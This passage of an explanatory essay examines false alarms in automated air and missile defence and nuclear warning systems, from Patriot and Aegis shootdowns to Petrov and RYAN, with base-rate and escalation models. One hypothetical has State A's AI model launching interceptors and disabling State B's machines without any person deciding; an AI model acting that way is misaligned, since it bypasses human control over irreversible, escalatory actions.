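Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of friendly flights. (These rates are hypothetical, not Patriot's.) On average it detects 8.91 of the nine missiles and raises 41 false alarms. Only 8.91 of its 49.91 alarms are real, or about 18%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

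P(attack | alarm) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The result matches Hawley's 18% only by coincidence. His figure is the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft, whereas this one is the share of alarms that are real, so the other 82% are false.

Perfect detection would barely help, since only nine of 50 alarms (18%) would be real. For 90% of alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm for every nine real ones. That means about one false alarm in 41,000 flights, compared with one in 1,000 for the original detector.

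Designers could get there by demanding stronger evidence. To see how many more attacks the system would then miss, suppose the software gives every object a threat score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmless objects and of attacks follow two bell curves of equal width. Once the 99% and 0.1% figures fix the distance between the curves, the threshold determines everything else:

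| Threshold | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 410 | 2% |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| High | 91% | 0.0024% | 1 | 89% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches nine more missiles in every 1,000 but makes false alarms ten times as common. A high threshold misses about one missile in 11. Real threat scores may not follow bell curves, but the trade-off exists whenever a detector uses a threshold to separate groups whose scores overlap.

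Better sensors or a separate source of information can reduce both kinds of error. IFF could be that source. If it correctly identified 90% of the aircraft that set off the 41 false alarms, about four would remain, and 68% of the alarms would be real. This works only if IFF failures are unrelated to whatever triggered the alarm. A damaged jet might approach its base on an odd path and also have a broken transponder. Both checks would then fail together, like the software versions that shared a flaw.

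The calculation also simplifies what happened in Iraq by counting each flight once. About 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, and the Defense Science Board put their possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, two shootdowns would mean one fatal mistake per million, yet friendly aircraft still made up 18% of Patriot's targets. Observations of the same aircraft aren't independent, so multiplying separate probabilities wouldn't give the danger to a flight.

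The calculation also assumes that every aircraft faces the same risk, but one with a faulty transponder heading towards a battery is in much more danger than most. It uses one base rate for the whole month, although an alarm is far more believable if other sensors have just detected a launch. It leaves out false tracks caused by interference, like the one that led to the F/A-18's loss, and the possibility that a crew will decide not to shoot after an alarm.

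State A's network makes a million observations a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce an average of one false alarm a day, and in peacetime every alarm would be false.

A crew may still be right to fire on an alarm that is probably false. Bertuccelli points out that shooting down a friendly aircraft might kill fewer than ten people, while failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths. Suppose a mistaken shot kills 10 people, a missed attack kills 1,000, and the interceptor always works. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, holding fire leads to 1,000*p* deaths on average and firing leads to 10(1 − *p*). Firing is better when *p* is above about 1%, so a crew facing an 18% chance of a real attack should fire.

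But a missile would kill 1,000 people only if it carried a chemical warhead or hit a very crowded target. If it would kill only 30, *p* would have to exceed 25% to justify firing, so the crew should wait. If the object could be either a missile that would kill 1,000 people or an airliner carrying 290, the crew should fire only if *p* is above about 22%. The software can estimate *p*, but someone has to judge how much harm a mistake would do, and that can change from one alarm to the next.

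### Does a human in the decision help?

An operator may have information that the software lacks, such as that a group of friendly jets is due home or that no other radar has detected a launch, but this helps only if the operator checks the software's judgement against it. Hawley found that the Patriot crews of 2003 showed automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough.

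Hawley investigated at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss. Vane worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation" and described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley did not put most of the blame on the operators. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but engineers had not fully fixed the problem and training did not prepare crews for it. Crews practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The culture in Patriot units was to react quickly and trust the system without question.

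Hawley says he warned about much of this in a 1992 paper, and that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This is his own account, but his diagnosis agrees with the Defense Science Board's criticism of crews trained to trust the software.

He concludes more broadly that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. They become slower to notice trouble when they have little to do, and they lose skills they no longer practise. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. State A's officers would have the same difficulty, because most of the alarms they saw would be false and a real one might come once in a career.

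According to Brookings, Patriot crews now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, though they still usually use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The Army also added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He still supports automatic operation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people who trust the machine too little can also lose the battle.

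Human operators can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and some wrongly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people aboard.

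Navy investigators found from the ship's Aegis recordings that the airliner had been climbing and that its transponder had been sending a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, possibly because his IFF equipment was still set to the area around the airport and had picked up another aircraft there. The display gave the airliner's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings during a gunfight. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to misread the evidence. The crew would have done better to trust the machine's measurements, so automation bias was not the problem.

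In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, a weapon the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing at ships. The jet's two crew members saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected just in time. Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire.

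According to Air Force Times' account of the Navy's investigation, the ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share information, was also unreliable and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The display labelled the two jets "unknown". After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain, who was monitoring events for the carrier group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

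Gettysburg had arrived in the Red Sea only days earlier, and it had spent nearly 60% of its time under way apart from the aircraft carrier whose jets it shot at. The U.S. Navy blamed the ship's limited training with the rest of its group, the group's poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Officials said the incident was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Several of Gettysburg's crew could have objected, but they were all working with the same bad information.

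These cases can't show how often human operators prevent mistakes. Investigators write long reports about aircraft that crews shoot down, but usually not about alarms that crews correctly ignore. A famous exception is the warning of nuclear attack that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983. To measure the benefit of human operators, a military would need records of every alarm, including those on which its operators held fire. The shootdowns do show that putting a human in the decision isn't enough without reliable information and enough time to use it.

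### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two days, defences in Kuwait first missed a real attack and then shot down friendly aircraft.

American soldiers at Port Shuaiba took shelter in bunkers at seven o'clock on the morning of 1 March. When loudspeakers announced an "all clear" at about 9:38, they returned to work and took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof of their command post and killed six of them. The US Army's report on the attack, which the Associated Press obtained in December 2026, found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries the agency's account. A person familiar with the findings told The Washington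 Post that a jet-powered Shahed drone had dived vertically onto the building, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

This was a missed detection, but it's unclear how far the sensors were at fault. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers and that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. One soldier told investigators that he knew of no air defence at the port. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the only American air-defence support came from a Patriot system, poorly suited to shooting down drones, near another base. If so, a more sensitive alarm threshold on that Patriot might have made little difference. The soldiers could not tell from the "all clear" that the defences had a gap.

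The next morning, as more Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command at first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and many people assumed that ground-based missiles had hit the jets. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) notes that Central Command would not confirm this while it was investigating. In September, Congressional Research Service figures described in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) listed the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, a classification that does not establish who fired or why.

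The deaths at the port may have made the second mistake more likely. A source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets. After missing an attack, people may demand less evidence before they shoot, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold in the table above. That is a guess in this case, and there could be simpler explanations. It is not known whether the American jets' IFF was on. A former US Air Force pilot found the incident "perplexing", because a pilot on an air-defence mission should first challenge an unknown aircraft by IFF, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

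If the Journal's account is right, a person in a cockpit chose to fire all three missiles, so a rule requiring human judgement before every shot would not have saved the jets.

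## False warnings of nuclear attack

There are few records of the alarms that operators rightly ignore, but in 1980, after several false alarms, two senators counted how often the American missile-warning system had led officers to consider whether an attack was under way. Accounts of a few Soviet and Russian alarms have also become public. In all of these cases, a machine signaled an attack and people had minutes to decide whether to believe it.

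### Two kinds of sensor

A missile-warning system has to determine whether an object is a missile, where it is going, how many others are with it and whether they amount to an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) puts the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country retaliates when its sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed, so it has to make the whole decision within the flight time.

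The American system used infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two have different weaknesses. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can resemble exhaust to a satellite, but radar would not detect it. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can fool a radar, as one did in October 1979, but the satellites would not have detected a recent launch to match it.

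Suppose that each kind of sensor falsely reports an attack ten times a year, at random, and that each report lasts 15 minutes. Commanders who acted on a report from either sensor would face 20 false alarms a year. If they waited for both to agree, they would face one about every 175 years. Waiting would delay the warning, since the radar can't confirm anything until the missile comes into view. The calculation assumes that no single cause can trigger false reports from both sensors at once, but the computers that collect data from both are an obvious possible cause.

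American officers handled warnings in three stages. Hart and Goldwater's counts run from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Stage | Who takes part | Times called |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

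Officers therefore considered a possible attack nearly twice a week. Every alarm was false, as the base-rate calculation would predict. Four reached the second stage, and their causes were the falling rocket body, simulated data in a computer, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union's own warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had only recently entered service when they produced the best-known false alarm of the Cold War. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how their design was meant to prevent false alarms. Each satellite viewed the American missile fields across the edge of the Earth from about 32,000 km above northern Europe. At this grazing angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, while sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would pass through a long stretch of air.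 The air would absorb much of the infrared light at the wavelengths the sensors probably used. It also hid a missile for roughly the first minute of its flight, which the designers accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the sun, an alignment possible near the autumn equinox. High clouds over Malmstrom, if there were any, were above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, and could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The computer reported one launch and then four more, perhaps as other clouds reflected sunlight.

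The alarm is well established. An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). But the mirror-like reflections from clouds over Malmstrom are a technical inference, which Forden and colleagues call a guess. It is also unclear whether the effect surprised the designers. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational.

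Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre that night. It was a tense month. Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise American attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. He nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he later gave several reasons:

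- He had learned in briefings that an American first strike would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles.
- The operators watching the satellite's raw picture could not see any missiles.
- The system was new and he knew its faults. He was deputy head of the department responsible for its algorithms, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).
- His console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which, according to the think tank Chatham House, made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach it under those conditions.

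He still put the odds at about 50/50.

Many accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing, but the timing makes it doubtful that this was a reason for Petrov's decision. Forden and colleagues say the Soviet radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took about 30 minutes to arrive, so they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov once said he had called his superiors after two minutes, and Russia Matters says he had ten minutes to decide. On either figure, he had to decide before the radars could help him, and their readings only confirmed afterwards that he was right.

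Petrov's interviews are not entirely consistent. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, notes that he sometimes credited the operators at the monitors and sometimes said he was forbidden to use their information. It also cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control system, but Podvig dates their formal acceptance to December 1982. There is no doubt that Petrov reported the alarm as false, but his reasoning is known mainly from his recollections years later.

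The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so that reflected sunlight could not cause false detections on both satellites at once. Engineers also changed the equipment and software to filter out such reflections.

### The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

In January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket, from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars tracked it and, by all indications, set off a false alarm. Satellite data helped to correct the error.

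Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. When the radar picked up the rest, the spent third stage was trailing behind, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage flew at a height and speed that matched a Trident's second stage, and the nosecone came off at about the right point.

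The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere to blind the radars before a larger attack. Russian satellites showed that nothing had left the American missile fields, which probably persuaded the leadership that no attack was coming from there. But the satellites could not rule out more Tridents from the Atlantic or Pacific. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

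Accounts differ on how far the alarm travelled. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for conferring with military leaders and authorising the first step towards a nuclear launch. Podvig doubts this because no informed, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the Norwegian launch. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its procedures.

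The satellite check was also less dependable than it looked. By 2000, most of the satellites had failed or drifted, and American analysts estimated that the rest could watch the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. If a similar rocket had been launched during a gap in coverage, Russia could have had only radar data to judge it by.

### The training tape and the faulty chip

Having two kinds of sensor did not prevent the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because both alarms began in computers downstream of the sensors.

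Early on 9 November 1979, displays at the North American air defence command (NORAD) and other command posts showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles. Most accounts say that someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says only that test data had entered the system inadvertently. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a 3 a.m. call reporting some 250 missiles. Unredacted (2012) quotes the story, but it is second-hand, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

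The officers checked the raw satellite data, and after about six minutes it was clear that the satellites had detected no launches. The radar sites had detected none either. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made people sceptical from the start. NORAD then built a site for testing software away from the live system.

A Soviet commander had caused a similar alarm in January 1978 while showing a radar station to a senior party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the simulated missiles from China triggered an alarm at every higher command post, including the General Staff's. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

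A failed computer chip caused false warnings of a missile attack on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD reported no launches, but the bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed launches of land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post began to receive warnings too.

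NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers concluded within minutes that the warnings were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts.

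An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew the warning was false, so the four second-stage conferences in the table were not equally serious. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again.

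NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. In most situations, Strategic Air Command's duty officer would now compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. In 1985 testimony, GAO put the cost of correcting the problems with the 46-cent chip and the lax test procedures at more than $16 million.

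### How close were the close calls?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations in charge of nuclear weapons had come closer to disaster than their clean record suggested, and that secrecy and self-interest kept them from learning from their mistakes. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will eventually combine in ways no one planned for, and that extra safeguards add complications of their own. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* also concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

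The French strategist Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017). He found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and he does not think luck explains why nuclear weapons went unused.

American officials also disagreed about how serious the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater found that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people corrected the machines' error before anyone took an irrevocable step. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

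Both sides can cite the same incident because they judge it by different measures. Sagan's side looks at how often something went wrong and whether it happened again, and on that the evidence favours him. The chip failed seven months after the test-data alarm, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events continued after the repairs. Tertrais's side looks at how much still stood between the fault and a launch, which in 1979 and 1980 was a good deal. Checking the raw satellite data was standard procedure, and the president never joined a conference.

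Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, makes the strongest case against the popular story of the 1983 false alarm. In 2000 he co-wrote the article that called the incident "all but disastrous", but he now thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The alarm had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all three had believed it, political and military leaders would still have had to agree on a "preliminary command". Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and the preliminary command only opened the channels for one. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch, because Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive a first strike.

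If that is right, Petrov was a useful safeguard, but one of several. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews, since hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents are available. He also wrote for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig's argument is less reassuring about the present, because Russia's published doctrine has since 2020 allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and he says that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

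State A could not copy the Soviet safeguard of waiting for an explosion. A retaliatory force can wait if enough of it will survive, but an interceptor has to fire before the missile lands. However, a mistaken interception would usually do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike.

The American counts can't settle the dispute. None of the 147 possible threats led to a missile attack conference. If the alarms were independent and equally likely to lead to one, this rules out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 2% per alarm. At 98 such alarms a year, a 2% chance would mean a false alarm reaching the president about twice a year. Similarly, 60 years without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 5%. The record may also understate the risk, because if one of these alarms had led to all-out war, there might be nobody left to count them. The political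 scientist Andrew Bennett warns that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample, because governments keep others secret. He thinks a fuller list could at least help set a lower bound on the risk.

### Could software have reached Petrov's conclusion?

The computer had classified its sensor data as missile launches with the highest reliability rating. Petrov also considered how the United States would begin a nuclear war. More sensor data of the same kind would not have been enough to identify the false alarm.

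Software could have that knowledge too. Suppose the satellite data put the probability of an attack at 50%, as they did for Petrov, and that only 1% of real first strikes would begin with as few as five missiles, while 50% of false alarms would show that few. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of an attack to about 2%. A programmer could add this in a few lines, and Chatham House accepts that an algorithm could take the number of missiles into account. But it doubts that programmers can anticipate every possibility, or that a system trained in one environment will work in another.

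In the 1979 false alarm, test data showed hundreds of missiles, as a real first strike might. Suppose 90% of real strikes would look like that, but only 1% of false alarms would. Software that started by treating a real attack and a false alarm as equally likely would then have assigned a probability of about 99% to a real attack. Judging warnings by the number of missiles would have helped in 1983 but made the 1979 alarm worse. In 1995, a single rocket caused concern because it might have been the first move in a larger attack. An enemy who knew that State A's shield discounted small numbers of missiles could begin an attack with five.

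The software could address each of these problems by comparing processed warnings with raw sensor data, calculating when the sun would line up with a satellite and a missile field, and searching for notices of research launches. It might have done better than the Russian system in 1995, when a notice apparently got lost between offices. But engineers corrected most of these faults only after a false alarm had revealed them. Petrov knew enough about the system to suspect a fault without knowing about the clouds, even though his crew had found nothing wrong.

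An automated system would need to estimate the chance that it was wrong for a reason nobody had anticipated. Its own confidence score would be a poor guide, as the rating on Petrov's console was. Training data would also be limited, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack and every example would have to be simulated. A model trained only on the historical record could score perfectly by classifying every alarm as false, while one trained on simulated attacks might easily mistake another simulation, such as the 1979 test data, for a real attack.

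Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions and were skeptical of alarms. A more reliable system would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators would have less reason to doubt the ones it did raise.

Involving many people also means that each can judge an order separately. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the command posts of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 posts obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of State A's model would probably all have made the same decision.

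## How a false alarm can escalate between rival defences

A defence that shoots down an airliner by mistake does terrible harm, but the mistake escalates only if a rival treats it as an attack and responds. The United States and Iran did not go to war after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The American F-15E crews shot down over Kuwait were among allies.

Suppose the model in State A's defence network mistakes a falling rocket body for a missile from State B. The network launches interceptors, turns its radars to full power, disconnects State A's military computers from outside networks and disables some machines in State B that it classifies as part of the attack. State B's network detects rocket launches, radar beams and an intrusion, classifies them as the start of a war and responds in kind. State A's network then treats that response as confirmation of its original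 alarm. Within minutes, and without anyone having decided to fight, each side has real evidence of hostile acts by the other.

### What has to go wrong

A false alarm escalates in this way only if State B can see what State A's defences are doing, those actions look like preparations for an attack, State B's network responds without waiting for a person, and nobody stops the exchange in time.

State B can plausibly see at least some of the actions. Its warning satellites would detect the launch of a large interceptor, and it could detect a radar by its transmissions. But much of what a defensive network does, such as reclassifying a track or raising an internal alert level, leaves no outward sign.

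Some defensive actions look more like an attack than others. Tracking would soon show that an interceptor was not heading for State B's cities. Jamming a radar, moving launchers out of their bases or disabling foreign computers is harder to interpret, because a state about to attack would do the same things. Drexler's idea of weapons that inspectors can recognise as defensive would help more with interceptors than with cyber defences that break into an attacker's network, since those use much the same tools as the attacker.

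The assumption of an automatic response has the least historical support. Officers talked to one another before acting on the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and no nuclear power is known to let software alone order a nuclear launch. Below the nuclear level, automatic responses are already common, in security software and in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic mode. Rival systems could therefore exchange several rounds of responses before a human became involved.

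### How responses multiply

Let *m* be the average number of further responses that each response triggers. One false alarm causes one response, then *m* more in the next round, then *m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the average total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

The average total is 2 responses when *m* = 0.5 and 10 when *m* = 0.9, and at 1 it has no limit. Small increases in *m* therefore have a much larger effect near 1. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a response to the average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Engineers could make a network slightly quicker to react several times without noticing any difference, and then find that another small change greatly increases the number of responses.

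Chain lengths also vary widely around the average. If the number of further responses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, 41% of false alarms at *m* = 0.9 provoke no response, and a minority of long chains accounts for most of the average of ten. A few false alarms without a response are therefore weak evidence that *m* is low. American bomber crews went to their aircraft on false warnings three times in 1979 and 1980, and no Soviet military response is known. On the same Poisson assumption, three such incidents rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of *m* above about 1.

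Each of the four assumptions becomes a factor in the model. Suppose one response consists of 20 actions. State B's sensors pick up 90% of them, its software mistakes a fifth of those for attacks, and it is set to answer half of the mistaken ones automatically. That makes 20 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.8 further responses, enough for a runaway exchange unless people cancel some of them first.

### How much time there is to stop them

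The number of responses people can cancel depends on how quickly they recognise false alarms. Suppose this takes two minutes on average and the times are exponentially distributed, so an unresolved alarm is equally likely to be resolved in the next minute however long it has been open. The share still open after *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/2). If the network waits ten minutes before responding, 0.7% of false alarms are still open when it acts, compared with 22% if it waits three minutes.

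Multiplying these shares by 1.8 gives *m* for each waiting time:

| Time before the network responds | False alarms still open | *m* | Average total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 minutes | 22% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 2 minutes | 37% | 0.66 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 61% | 1.09 | No limit |

Cutting the wait from ten minutes to three makes little difference to the total, but cutting it from three to one leaves the total with no limit. The total depends on the ratio of the waiting time to the checking time. Officers took about six minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979. If that were the average, 61% of alarms would still be open after three minutes, the same as in the bottom row. AI could also make checking faster, and if it shortened both times by the same proportion, *m* would not change.

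The figures are invented, and the model leaves a good deal out. It counts responses without weighting them by severity, so a closed network connection counts as much as a missile. Real alarms probably don't follow the exponential pattern, because people resolve the easy ones quickly and the hard ones stay open. In a real crisis, *m* would also change. Each side would become more suspicious after the first exchange, which would raise *m*, or its leaders might become frightened enough to switch off the automatic responses.

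### RYAN's 292 warning signs

The Soviet Union built a warning programme on the idea that an enemy's precautions would reveal its plans. The programme, called RYAN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise first strike. The KGB told its senior officers about it in May 1981. According to a CIA account, Moscow sent its stations abroad much more urgent instructions in February 1983.

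The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorted the warning signs into political, military, intelligence, civil-defence and economic ones. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer put the number of signs at 292 in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentary. Agents monitored the White House parking lot, blood bank stocks and sudden house moves by prominent people. Some of this monitoring was sensible, such as the work that found the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

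RYAN supports the assumption that defensive measures can look like preparations for attack. The KGB had good sources inside NATO and knew in detail how the alliance planned to detect a Soviet-led attack in time to defend itself, but still concluded that this "crisis management" system could also support an attack.

The indicators could also seem to confirm one another when there was no attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a "vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and Moscow, alarmed by their reports, asked for more. Several reports might therefore all have been prompted by Moscow's own questions.

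A military exercise could do the same. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Participants put on protective gear, moved to an alternate headquarters and used a new format for nuclear messages. The larger exercise it belonged to had flown 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence. The KGB's catalogue listed signs of all these kinds, and one harmless cause produced them together.

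Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that each warning sign is ten times as likely before an attack as in normal times. Three independent signs would raise the probability to about 9%. But if an exercise always produces all three together, the second and third signs add no information, and the probability is only about 0.1%. An analyst who treats the signs as independent would then overestimate the probability of an attack by a factor of about 90.

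When a list is long, some indicators will also appear by chance. By 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each of those appeared by chance once in 100 months, agents would see about two every month. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three commentators, found no sign in the files that either service had ranked the indicators or decided how many would mean war. The files mention the risk of false conclusions only in passing.

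It is much less clear that RYAN brought the world close to war. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November 1983 Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations about a non-existent alert at American bases. No RYAN report from that month has come to light. The KGB set up its special RYAN division only in 1984, and the East Germans did not start collecting in earnest until 1985, so the programme may have been rudimentary during the 1983 scare. Yuri Andropov, who launched it, had told the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The last head of the KGB dismissed RYAN as window dressing, saying it regularly reported that nobody planned to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

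Fischer has changed his emphasis. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) presented the alert as part of a Soviet war scare. In the later commentary, he names himself as the most culpable of the writers mesmerised by Gordievsky's stark cables. He still thinks both sides really feared war, even if the threat was not real.

RYAN is therefore better evidence that one side can mistake the other's precautions for threats than that such mistakes lead to escalation. Its watchers saw Western precautions and took them as threats, but nothing followed automatically, because the reports passed through people who had time to doubt them. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wrote that someone had to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. The Soviets had wanted computers to process the indicators but apparently never solved the software problems. Modern AI probably could process all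 292 overlapping indicators, and it would do so much faster than officers who thought the task a waste of time.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

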